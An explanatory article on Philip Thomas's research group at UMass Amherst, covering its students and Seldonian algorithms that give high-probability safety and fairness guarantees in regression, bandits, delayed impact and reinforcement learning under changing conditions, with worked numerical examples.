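# Philip S. Thomas's research group at UMass Amherst: its students, its safety guarantees and its influence

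## The laboratory, its people and the guarantee they share

Philip S. Thomas is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he co-directs the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. The laboratory works on AI safety and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. With students and colleagues, Thomas developed Seldonian algorithms, which are learning algorithms that limit the probability of returning a model that breaks a condition. The user chooses both the condition and the limit. For example, a university might require that a model for predicting grades not underrate women relative to men, or a doctor might require that a new rule for insulin doses not make low blood sugar more common.

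Andrew Barto founded the laboratory. He came to UMass as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977 and worked out the foundations of reinforcement learning with his doctoral student Richard Sutton, when few people took the subject seriously. The two received the 2024 Turing Award for this work, according to UMass Amherst's *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society* (2025). Thomas and his co-director, Bruno Castro da Silva, both finished their PhDs under Barto in 2015. Thomas's thesis was *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. He then did a postdoc with Emma Brunskill at Carnegie Mellon, and has directed the laboratory since 2017. Da Silva worked at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil when the first Seldonian papers came out, and later joined UMass. In August 2024 the university hosted the first Reinforcement Learning Conference, which drew more than 500 people.

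The Seldonian idea grew out of online advertising. In 2015 Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published methods for checking, from logged data alone, whether a new policy for choosing adverts would do at least as well as a chosen baseline. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The methods could enforce only one condition, that performance should not fall below the baseline. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) let users write their own conditions. The fuller version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in November 2019, three years after the first submission, and added experiments on classification. Stephen Giguere, then a doctoral student, and Yuriy Brun, a software engineering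 professor at UMass, focused on those experiments.

### Who is who

Thomas's *Authors of Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, from around the time of the *Science* paper, lists six students who were then working on Seldonian algorithms. Giguere, Blossom Metevier, Yash Chandak and James Kostas belonged to the laboratory. Sarah Brockman had worked on a Seldonian algorithm for online tutorials as an undergraduate and was by then a master's student under Brun. A. Pinar Ozisik, a computer security student under Brian Levine, came to the subject by showing how to break the guarantees.

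| Doctoral student | PhD | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Giguere | 2021 | Classifiers with fairness guarantees |
| Yash Chandak | 2022 | Reinforcement learning for practical use, including when conditions change over time |
| Scott Jordan | 2022 | How to measure and compare reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Chris Nota | 2023 | Theory of policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps |
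| James Kostas | 2025 | Coagent networks, an alternative to standard neural network training |
| Dhawal Gupta | Defence scheduled for 28 May 2026 | Working out which earlier actions led to a later reward |
| Blossom Metevier | Defence announced | Fair algorithms for sequential learning |
| Will Schwarzer | Proposal scheduled for 25 June 2026 | Alignment failures in artificial agents |

Of the graduates, Chandak has the best-documented later career, with a postdoc under Brunskill, who was by then at Stanford, and a job on the technical staff of the AI company Cohere from 2024. Kostas's dissertation, *Coagent Networks* (2025), is about networks whose units behave partly at random and need not all run at the same pace. The *PhD Thesis Defense* notice on UMass Amherst's calendar gives Gupta's date and lists da Silva and Thomas as the thesis advisers. The calendar also lists Schwarzer's proposal.

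Metevier's status is less clear. She proposed her thesis, *Fair Algorithms for Sequential Learning Problems*, in spring 2024, and UMass Amherst posted a *PhD Thesis Defense* notice with that title, but she still calls herself a final-year candidate on her website.

Much of this work has no direct connection with safety guarantees. Jordan and Nota published mostly on reinforcement learning itself, and Kostas's dissertation is about how networks learn. The Seldonian papers share one definition and one basic procedure.

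### Putting the requirement on the algorithm

In machine learning, the designer usually picks an objective, such as small prediction errors, and the algorithm searches a set of possible models for the one that scores best. A user who wants to rule out some behaviour can try to do so in two ways. One is to add a penalty to the objective with a weight, λ, but then somebody has to find a λ large enough to prevent the behaviour and small enough to keep the model accurate. The other is to remove the models that produce the behaviour from the set, but this requires knowing in advance which ones they are, and nobody knows, for example, which settings of a large neural network will make a robot hurt someone.

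Thomas and colleagues put the requirement on the algorithm instead. Let D be the training data, a the algorithm, and a(D) the model that it returns. The user supplies a behavioural constraint g, a function that scores undesirable behaviour so that a model is acceptable when g is at most 0. The user also picks a failure probability, δ. The designer's job is to build an algorithm for which

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

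The probability in the formula refers to the random draw of the training set D. With δ = 0.05, if one drew many complete training sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5 runs in 100 would return an unacceptable model. This does not mean that a particular model has a 95% chance of being acceptable, since that model either meets the condition or fails it.

The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who predicts the future in probabilities. Asimov's laws of robotics are absolute, and an algorithm that had to be certain it would never do harm could never act.

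Designing a Seldonian algorithm takes three steps. The designer first states the goal mathematically, which is to find the most useful algorithm among those that satisfy the probability condition. Next, the designer creates an interface that lets users express g without knowing its value for any model. On UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* site, Thomas gives the example of a user who types |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, meaning that the rates of false negatives for men and women may differ by at most 0.1. Another interface requires even less of users, who only mark the past records in which something bad happened. Finally, the designer writes the algorithm, which must satisfy the probability condition. The designer tries to make it as useful as possible, but it doesn't have to be the most useful one, since designers rarely find the best algorithm for any problem.

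### Candidate selection and the safety test

Testing every possible model on the data and keeping the best of those that look safe doesn't reliably prevent unsafe results, because each test has its own chance of error and a search through many models tends to find models that passed by luck. The probability of ending up with an unsafe model can then be as high as δ multiplied by the number of models. At δ = 0.05, that upper limit reaches 100% with twenty models.

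The basic Seldonian algorithm splits its data and tests a single model. In the regression version, candidate selection uses 20% of the data to look for the model with the best objective value among those it predicts will pass the safety test. The safety test uses the other 80% to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g. If the bound is at most 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found (NSF). The candidate cannot be overfitted to the test data, because candidate selection never uses those data.

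With Student's t-test, the bound is

upper bound = ḡ + t × s/√n

where ḡ is the average of g over the n held-out cases, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that depends on δ and n.

Suppose the candidate has ḡ = −0.05 and s = 0.4, and the user has chosen δ = 0.05. With 400 held-out cases, s/√n is 0.02 and t is about 1.65, so the bound is −0.05 + 0.033, or about −0.017, and the candidate passes. With only 100 held-out cases, s/√n doubles to 0.04 and t is about 1.66, so the bound is about +0.016 and the algorithm returns NSF, even though the model's measured behaviour is the same. The candidate needs roughly 175 held-out cases to pass.

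Thomas and colleagues therefore double the margin during candidate selection, to avoid picking candidates that would only just pass. With 400 test cases and the same spread, candidate selection would look for a model whose estimated g is below about −0.066. If the estimate then rises to −0.05 on the test data, the model still passes.

The t-test is an approximation because it treats the sample average as normally distributed, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on it quasi-Seldonian. A strict version can use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for independent cases whatever their distribution, as long as their range is known. The strict version needs much more data, a tradeoff that most practical Seldonian work faces in some form. If each case in the example could score anywhere from −1 to 1, the same candidate would need about 2,400 held-out cases to pass under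 Hoeffding's inequality. In a simulated hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues found that their strict regression algorithm needed around 300,000 training records to return a model more often than not, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. The strict algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit, and the t-test version did so less often than the permitted 5%.

### The evidence in the 2019 paper

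For a test on real data, Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exam scores. A university could use such predictions to filter applications.

They defined unfairness as a gap between the average prediction errors for men and women. A model may predict different averages for the two groups if their real averages differ, but it may not overrate one group relative to the other. They set g to the size of this gap minus 0.05 grade points, and δ to 0.05.

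Linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest all rated women about 0.27 grade points too low relative to men. Three variants of the Seldonian regression algorithm reduced the gap to between 0.01 and 0.03, and none of them returned NSF. The smaller gap came with slightly less accurate predictions overall.

An ordinary penalty with the right weight could also keep the gap within the limit here. The gap shrank to 0.04 with λ = 1 but stayed at 0.26 with λ = 0.1. When Thomas and colleagues gave the Seldonian algorithm the same two penalties, it stayed within the limit with both. Its advantage is that the model's fairness no longer depends on choosing λ well.

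This experiment illustrates the probability guarantee well but is a weak test of it. Thomas and colleagues trained on all but one of the students, predicted that student's grade, and repeated this for every student. Any two of the 43,303 training sets are almost identical, so the runs are close to repeats of a single run.

Their classification experiment is better evidence. They trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, and drew 250 fresh training samples at each sample size. The Seldonian classifiers broke the chosen condition in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition. That comparison is a little harsh, since neither method was meant for all five, but on small training sets both often failed even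 at the definitions they were built for. The Seldonian classifiers sometimes lost accuracy or returned NSF when samples were small.

The paper's third application was insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, in a simulator of human metabolism. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never switched to a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

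### What the guarantee takes for granted

A Seldonian guarantee is only as good as the conditions behind it, and there are several.

The guarantee depends on representative data, because the basic algorithm assumes that the records are independent draws from the population the model will later serve. If a university starts recruiting from different schools, its applicants no longer match the population used in the original safety test. Thomas and colleagues left open whether bounds that tolerate such shifts could preserve the guarantee. Giguere and Metevier later worked on one kind of shift, a change in how common different groups are.

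The guarantee also assumes that conditions stay the same. Grading standards drift and a patient's metabolism changes with age, so even a perfect sample of last year's cases can mislead. Chandak studied this problem in reinforcement learning. The records must also be uncorrupted, whether by a faulty sensor or by someone who alters entries on purpose, and Ozisik worked on this problem.

The t-test bound relies on an approximation that is usually reasonable for averages over many ordinary cases but can be badly wrong when harms are rare. Suppose the user will tolerate a serious accident in one case out of 2,000, and the candidate's true rate is one in 1,000. A sample of 400 cases will contain no accidents about two times in three. The standard deviation is then zero, so the margin is zero and the candidate passes. The failure probability is therefore about 67%, not the 5% the user asked for.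 A strict bound would avoid this error but would need far more data.

The function g has to measure the harm that people care about. Thomas and colleagues say explicitly that their framework does not give machines human values or protect against behaviour the user never thought of. Choosing g can also mean choosing between conflicting definitions of fairness. In their hiring example, no useful model can have both equal average errors and equal average predictions for the two groups, so a Seldonian algorithm required to satisfy both should return NSF. A g based only on predictions can also miss how those predictions later affect people. Metevier and Aline Weber, another of the laboratory's doctoral students, worked on this problem, which is called delayed impact.

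Finally, "No Solution Found" (NSF) has to be a tolerable answer. It often is, as when a clinic that gets NSF can keep its current dosing rule. Thomas and colleagues concede that the approach may not be viable when no acceptable rule exists yet and somebody must decide immediately.

The guarantee counts NSF as acceptable behaviour, so an algorithm that always returned NSF would be Seldonian but useless. The limit δ applies to all runs, including those that end in NSF. If an algorithm returned NSF nine times in ten and an unacceptable model one time in twenty, it would satisfy δ = 0.05, yet half of the models it did return would be unacceptable. Rerunning the algorithm after an NSF adds risk, because each new run has its own chance of up to δ of returning an unacceptable model. Five runs at δ = 0.05 can bring the total risk to 25%, and that figure assumes that every run meets its own guarantee.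 Testing successive candidates on the same held-out records would undermine that assumption, because the records would start to influence which candidates get tested.

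## Fairness guarantees for decisions about people

In the grade-prediction experiments, the algorithm could check any model's predictions because the data included every student's actual grade average. Records of decisions are rarely this complete. For example, a bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Metevier, Giguere and their colleagues extended the safety test to incomplete records like these, and later to changing populations and to harms that appear only after a decision.

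### RobinHood

Metevier, Giguere, Brockman and four colleagues presented RobinHood in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It deals with contextual bandits, a simple kind of reinforcement learning problem. A program is given some information about a person (the context), picks an action and receives a reward for that action. Its choice has no effect on who comes next. A tutoring website might use a student's background to pick one of two tutorials, then record the student's test score. It has no data on how the same student would have scored after the other tutorial.

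RobinHood works offline, learning from a log of past choices rather than experimenting on new people. It evaluates a new, untried policy using importance sampling, which reweights the logged outcomes. An outcome counts for more if the new policy would have picked the action that led to it more often than the old policy did.

Users write their fairness definitions as formulas, as in Thomas's false-negative example. A user could also require the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be similar for both sexes, and formulas can include average rewards. RobinHood computes a confidence interval for each quantity in the formula and combines the intervals by ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the held-out data give an interval for the false negative rate of 0.22 to 0.28 for men and 0.25 to 0.30 for women. The difference then lies between −0.08 and 0.03, so its size is at most 0.08. If the user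 tolerates a difference of 0.10, the upper bound on g is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, and the policy passes.

This flexibility requires more data. The intervals all have to hold at once, so each gets only part of the failure probability δ, which makes it wider. The arithmetic also combines the worst-case values of all the quantities together. A long formula can therefore end in NSF where a short one would have passed.

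Metevier lists three tests of RobinHood on her website. The first was a tutoring system, for which the team ran its own user study and tried several new fairness definitions. The second applied well-known definitions to the Statlog German credit data, a public file of 1,000 loan applicants. The third used criminal recidivism data from the news organisation ProPublica. In all three, RobinHood found fair policies that performed competitively with those from other bandit algorithms.

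RobinHood searches for a candidate using black-box optimisation, which tries out settings and looks only at how well each one scores. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) objects that this is hard to apply to large datasets with many variables. A poor search produces worse policies and more NSFs, but it doesn't affect the guarantee, because the safety test works the same way however the candidate was found.

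### Shifty: when the mix of people changes

Like the basic algorithm, RobinHood needs representative data. In 2022 Giguere, Metevier and colleagues partly relaxed this requirement with Shifty, a family of algorithms for demographic shift, where some groups become more or less common between training and use.

A small example shows how an ordinary guarantee can fail. Suppose a university's grade model underrates women relative to men by 0.09 points among applicants from state schools and by 0.01 points among applicants from private schools, and that men and women come from the two kinds of school in equal proportions. If 30% of applicants come from state schools, the overall gap is

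0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.034

which is inside a limit of 0.05. If the university then recruits more widely and the share rises to 60%, the gap becomes 0.058 and the model breaks the limit. Nothing about the model has changed, and nothing was wrong with the original safety test.

When the user knows the future shares, Shifty can reweight the old records to match them. If state school applicants go from 30% to 60%, each of their records counts double. When the user doesn't know the shares, they can give a range for each group, and Shifty searches those ranges for the mix that maximizes the upper bound on g. The candidate passes only if this maximum is at most 0. In the example, the gap reaches 0.05 when half the applicants come from state schools. A range of 20% to 45% would give a worst gap of 0.046, which might pass with enough data to keep the statistical margin below 0.004. A range of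 20% to 60% should return NSF.

Shifty's main appeal is that it needs no data from the new population. The team tested it on the UCI Adult Census data, a standard set of US income records, and on the Brazilian university data. According to Metevier, Shifty's models avoided bias under demographic shift, while those from existing methods did not.

The guarantee covers changes in how many people are in each group, but not changes within a group. If the university's new state school applicants are better prepared than the old ones, reweighting the old ones won't help. The user also has to choose the right groups and accurate ranges, and the data must record each person's group correctly. Metevier and Thomas have a working paper on methods meant to work even when group labels contain errors.

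### ELF and the later effects of a prediction

All the definitions so far measure the fairness of a decision at the moment someone makes it. In 2018 Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that classifiers that look fair by such definitions can still hurt the groups they are supposed to protect. In the standard example, a bank that approves more loans for a disadvantaged group may seem fairer, but borrowers who default end up with worse finances than before.

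Liu and colleagues assumed that they knew the exact relationship between a prediction and its later effect. In practice hardly anyone does. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, presented an algorithm called ELF that replaces this knowledge with records. For each person, ELF needs the usual features and label, the prediction that an earlier model made, and some measure of how the person fared afterwards, such as their savings rate two years later. The user then sets a minimum, τ, for a group's average outcome:

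g = τ − (average later outcome for the group under the new model)

A natural choice for τ is the group's average under the old model, which requires the new model to leave the group no worse off.

The records show only what followed the old model's predictions, so ELF uses importance sampling, a technique from reinforcement learning. Suppose the old model predicted "will repay" for half of the applicants with a certain profile and "won't repay" for the rest. The first half later saved 10% of their income and the second half 4%. A new model would predict "will repay" for 80% of such people. ELF multiplies the first group's outcomes by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the second group's by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average is then (16 + 1.6)/2 = 8.8%, the same as if 80% of people saved 10% and 20% saved 4%. The safety test then applies a t-test or Hoeffding bound to the reweighted outcomes, as usual.

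This only works if the old model chose its predictions partly at random, with known probabilities, and gave every label some chance of being chosen. Weber and colleagues consider this condition easy to satisfy, since many common classifiers assign some probability to every label. That seems optimistic, because plenty of organisations always act on the most probable label. If a bank refuses everyone whose estimated chance of repayment is under 50%, it has no approvals in that group to learn from, and reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

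The other big assumption is that a prediction has the same effect on a given kind of person no matter which model makes it or when. Weber and colleagues admit that this is harder to defend when the impact is delayed. Measuring effects over ten years means using ten-year-old decisions, and the world may have changed a lot since then.

They tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care. The classifier predicted whether someone would have a full-time job after leaving the programme. The new model was required not to leave White or Black youth worse off than the old one did, with δ = 0.1 for each condition. Over 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a model that broke either condition. It needed at least 1,000 records to return any model, and with 4,096 records it returned one 91% of the time. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, against more than 90% for the alternatives,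 but the difference shrank as the data grew.

The alternatives were ordinary logistic regression and three methods that enforce conventional fairness definitions, including the quasi-Seldonian algorithms from the *Science* paper. All four always violated the condition for Black youth. An algorithm that guarantees one kind of fairness can therefore produce models that consistently violate another.

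But the later outcomes in this experiment were synthetic. Weber and colleagues generated each one from the formula

impact = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random number

where the prediction is 1 for "will have a job" and 0 otherwise, α sets how much predictions matter, and the random number has a different average for each race. The idea was that a favourable prediction might bring financial aid. Under this formula, the random part has the same average whichever model is in use, so it cancels out when one compares the new model with the old. What's left is α times the difference in how often the two models predict a job. Apart from sampling error, then, a new model meets the condition whenever it predicts employment at least as often as the old one did in both groups. That's a far simpler target than the welfare of people leaving foster care, and the competing methods had no reason to aim for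 it. The experiment is good evidence that the statistics work, and no evidence about what predictions do to foster youth.

### What changed in *Beyond Prediction*

*Beyond Prediction*, by Weber, Metevier and colleagues, presented a new version of the work at NeurIPS in 2025. It renamed the algorithm THEIA and replaced "delayed impact" with "repercussions", a broader term for anything measurable that happens after a model makes a prediction. The main example changed from bank loans to social media, where a platform might want to maximise engagement without making users more polarised. The procedure is nearly the same, except that smaller values now count as better, so g became the average repercussion minus τ.

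The paper also explains how to constrain quantities other than the mean. A user could limit the median, the variance or the average of the worst cases, or could require that two groups experience similar repercussions. The group comparison uses RobinHood's method of combining intervals.

The biggest addition is a second experiment, which used the financial records of 250,000 people who had applied for loans. The classifier predicted who would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment, and the new model was not allowed to leave either of two age groups worse off. THEIA again never broke a condition in 500 trials, and it always returned a model once it had at least 0.4% of the data, or about 1,000 people. This experiment also simulated the repercussions, but in a more complex way. Extra income helped people less the more they already had, and the relationship between predictions and repercussions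 changed after the old model's data had been collected.

This simulated change over time only partly addresses the worry from 2022. The proof still assumes that the old records represent current conditions, and Weber and colleagues leave evolving relationships to future work. THEIA coped with one change of a kind its theorem doesn't cover, but it could fail under a larger change or one in a different direction.

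In importance sampling, a few records with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Weber and colleagues argue that THEIA handles this known weakness automatically, because a model that differs a lot from the old one gets a wide confidence interval and usually fails the test. This protects the guarantee, but it also means that THEIA tends to favour models close to the one already in use, which is a limitation if that model is bad.

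*Fair Continuous Resource Allocation with Equality of Impact*, a second NeurIPS 2025 paper, is about the effects of deciding how much to give someone rather than which label to assign. ML Anthology's *Metevier, Blossom* page credits it to Metevier, Dennis Wei, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Thomas. Metevier had interned with Wei and Ramamurthy at IBM in 2021. Giving people equal amounts can easily have unequal effects. If an hour of tutoring raises scores by two points in one group and one point in another, the second group gets half the benefit from the same hours and needs twice as many to benefit equally.

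### Guarantees for models that don't exist yet

ELF and Shifty each certify a single model. Instead of models, companies increasingly release representations, which are numerical descriptions of people, texts or images that other organisations use as inputs to their own models. The company that makes the representation can't test those models, because most don't exist yet.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a framework called FRG. Thomas and Przemyslaw Grabowicz co-advised the work. FRG uses demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a positive prediction to each of two groups. The user sets a limit, ε, on the gap between the two rates, and g is the largest gap that any possible downstream model could produce, minus ε.

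Nobody can test every possible model, but it's enough to find the worst one. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, Luo and colleagues prove that

gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S)

where Ŷ is the prediction and S is the group. The bottom of the fraction doesn't depend on the model, so the worst model is the one whose predictions vary most closely with group membership. FRG therefore trains an adversary to guess each person's group from the representation. It runs the adversary on held-out people from both groups and computes a confidence interval for the gap. If even the far end of that interval is within ε, the representation passes.

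The tests used census income data, a second income dataset from California and health records, with δ = 0.1. FRG kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of trials and also returned a representation at least 90% of the time. Most of the six competing methods often exceeded the limit, especially when it was strict. FARE, another of the six, reliably stayed within the limit, but the bounds it could certify were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted.

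There were only 20 trials per setting, which is few for checking a 10% failure rate. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 13% would have no failures in 20 trials about 6% of the time. The consistent results across datasets and limits help, but the evidence is weaker than that from ELF's 500 trials.

The more serious problem is that the proof assumes the best possible adversary, while FRG uses the best one found in training. If someone later builds a stronger one, the real gap could exceed ε even though the representation passed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried mathematical bounds that need no adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

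FRG also shows how much can depend on the choice of fairness definition. Suppose a disease affects 12% of men and 4% of women. A perfect diagnostic model's positive prediction rates for the two groups would differ by 8 percentage points. With ε = 0.04, nobody can build that model on an FRG representation, so some patients will get the wrong diagnosis. For a hiring tool, the user might want that same limit.

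### Who chooses the definition?

More data doesn't resolve conflicts between fairness definitions, like the one in the hiring example. Suppose a model that flags people likely to reoffend is used on two groups of 1,000. In both groups, it flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. By these two measures, the model appears to treat the groups equally.

| | Group A | Group B |
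|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of those wrongly flagged | 15% | 3.75% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect model that correctly flags any reoffenders can equalise all three measures.

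The group thinks users should choose the definition of fairness. RobinHood accepts several definitions at once, lets users write new ones, and can return NSF if they conflict. One reviewer, on NeurIPS's page for *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), objected to calling the results "fair", arguing that RobinHood makes a model satisfy statistical properties and that fairness metrics are just examples of such properties.

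The reviewer was right about the word "fair". In these papers it always means "satisfies the g that somebody picked", and a reader who sees "fairness guarantee" will probably take it to mean more. But the group has a good case for leaving the choice of g open. Computer scientists have no special authority to decide whether a court should care more about wrongful flags or missed reoffenders, and building one definition into an algorithm would make that decision for everyone without disclosing it. Having to write down g at least lets other people see the choice and dispute it.

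Metevier and Thomas worked with Min-Hsuan Yeh and Austin Hoag on whether users should compare groups by subtracting their rates or dividing them. False positive rates of 1% and 4% are 3 points apart, as are rates of 40% and 43%, but in the first case one group's rate is four times the other's. According to Metevier, they concluded that users should prefer ratios unless the application gives a specific reason not to.

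The user gets NSF whether the definitions are incompatible or the dataset is too small, which limits its usefulness as a response to conflict. The consistency proof for ELF partly helps to tell these cases apart. If some model meets the conditions by some margin, the probability of NSF approaches zero as the data grow, so an NSF that persists with plenty of data suggests a conflict.

The bigger difficulty is that "the user" in all these examples is the bank, the university or the court, not the applicant or the defendant. Weber and colleagues note that an adversary could use ELF to enforce bias instead of reducing it. A more ordinary risk is that an organisation gets NSF under a demanding definition, then tries easier ones until one passes. People who see only the final guarantee won't know about the failed definitions or the risk added by the extra runs. Organisations could rule this out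 by publishing their definition before they run the algorithm, much as medical researchers register a trial before it starts.

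## Guarantees for reinforcement learning when conditions change or data are corrupted

RobinHood and ELF reweight the outcome of a single decision, but treating a patient takes a series of decisions, each of which affects what happens next. To test a new policy for such a task without trying it on anyone, the laboratory uses off-policy evaluation, which estimates the new policy's performance from data collected under another policy. This method still reweights outcomes by importance sampling, but it multiplies the weights from each step together.

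### Importance sampling over several steps

Suppose a treatment has two steps, and at each step a clinic gives drug A or drug B. The old policy picks each drug half the time, and the new policy would pick A 90% of the time. The ratio for each step is the new policy's probability of picking the recorded drug divided by the old policy's, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B. The weight of a patient's record is the product of its two ratios.

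| Drugs given | Outcome | Weight | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 | 3.24 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B, A | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B, B | 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |

With one record of each kind, the average weighted outcome is 3.6/4 = 0.9. This matches the new policy's true score, because 81% of its patients would get A twice and 18% would get A once. The old policy scores 0.5.

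A real log is never this balanced, so the safety test needs a margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives

lower bound = average − b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of records and b is the largest weighted outcome that could occur. Here b is 3.24. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.125, and a bound of 0.775 comfortably beats the old policy.

If the treatment has ten steps instead of two, the largest weight becomes 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and the margin grows to almost 14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Restoring the margin to 0.125 would take about 12 million records. The new policy would give A all ten times to 35% of patients, but the old one did so for only one patient in 1,024. A log of 1,000 patients has a 38% chance of containing no such patient, and if it contains one or two, they dominate the estimate.

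### Forecasting a policy's performance

Importance sampling estimates how a policy would have performed in the past, whereas Chandak, Jordan and colleagues tried to guarantee its future performance in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.) Suppose a candidate dosing rule would have scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the last three months, while the current rule scored 0.65 each month. A test that assumes stable conditions favours the candidate because its average is 0.7, but its downward trend points to a score of 0.5 next month.

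Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have scored in each past episode, such as one day of treatment. It then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. The curve is a sum of waves, which can follow seasonal patterns as well as slow drifts.

The forecast's uncertainty is hard to estimate because there is only one history to learn from. SPIN uses a method from econometrics called the wild bootstrap. It measures the error between each past estimate and the fitted curve, then flips a coin for each error and reverses its sign on tails. It adds the resulting errors back to the curve and fits a new curve to the result. Repeating this many times produces a range of forecasts, and their spread, after scaling, determines the confidence interval. Each error keeps its size and its place in time, so the resampled data preserve differences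 in noise between periods.

SPIN also forecasts the current policy's performance, since that may change too. It switches to the candidate policy only if the lower bound on the candidate's performance is above the upper bound on the current policy's. It splits the failure probability equally between the two bounds.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system, where a user's interests changed with the seasons, and on the diabetes simulator, where a patient's sensitivity to insulin drifted. They allowed a 5% failure rate. For the recommender, these were the shares of unsafe results:

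| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecasts without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test did worst when conditions changed slowly. Fast changes made its estimates so noisy that it usually kept the current policy. With slow changes, the estimates were clear enough for it to switch policies, but they were wrong about the result. This is the paper's most useful finding, because people usually justify ignoring the problem by saying that conditions change only slowly.

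SPIN came close to the 5% target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. Its theorem guarantees the stated confidence only as the number of past episodes grows without limit, so the guarantee is approximate for a real log. SPIN also reuses its test data in later tests, which weakens the guarantee further, though the resulting error was small compared with the error from assuming that nothing changes. When nothing did change, SPIN improved on the starting policy by 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test, because SPIN is more conservative.

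The method assumes that performance changes smoothly, so a broken sensor or a sudden change in the law can make it fail. It also assumes that the policy's actions don't cause the change. That's doubtful for recommender systems, which may well shape what their users like. Thomas lists a 2022 paper by Chandak on environments that change in response to actions.

### Bounding more than the average

A treatment policy with a good average outcome can still be terrible for a few patients. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), Chandak, Niekum and colleagues therefore bound the whole distribution of returns, where a return is the total reward from one episode. Their method, UnO, first estimates the probability that the return is at or below a given value by adding up the weights of the records with returns in that range and dividing by the total number of records. In the drug example, the estimated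 probability of an outcome of 0.5 or less is (0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04)/4 = 0.19, which again exactly matches the true probability.

UnO computes a confidence interval for this probability at several values, splitting δ among the intervals. Because the probability never falls as the value rises, these intervals also bound it everywhere in between. Together they form a band that contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. To bound any quantity, UnO finds the smallest and largest it can be for any distribution inside the band.

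Suppose the band for the two-step treatment puts the probability of outcome 0 between 0 and 0.02, and the probability of an outcome of 0.5 or less between 0.15 and 0.23. In the worst case, 2% of patients score 0, 21% score 0.5 and 77% score 1, for a mean of 0.875. In the best case, 15% score 0.5 and the rest score 1, for a mean of 0.925. The same two cases limit the average outcome among the worst-off tenth of patients, a measure of tail risk, to between 0.4 and 0.5. Limits on the variance and the median come from the same band, so all of these limits hold at once without dividing δ further.

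Although UnO is a general method, its bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a specialised method in simulations, and its bounds on the variance often needed about a tenth as much data. Bounds that depend on rare outcomes took more data to tighten than bounds on the median.

UnO can also allow for a limited change in conditions. If the user can say that no probability in the distribution will shift by more than some amount, UnO widens the band by that amount. This weakens guarantees about the people who fare worst the most. In the example, a shift of 0.05 lowers the lower bound on the mean from 0.875 to 0.825, and the lower bound for the worst-off tenth from 0.4 to 0.15.

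Large weights are still a problem for UnO. Chandak and colleagues note that the variance of its estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps. Like ELF, it needs the old policy's probabilities. If those were recorded, UnO can be used even if the old policy relied on information that isn't available to the new one, such as an applicant's race.

### From sampled tasks to new ones

A policy trained on some patients may fail on a new patient whose body works differently. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) treats each variation as a separate task. Its algorithms can train on a sample of tasks and give a probabilistic guarantee for new tasks from the same source.

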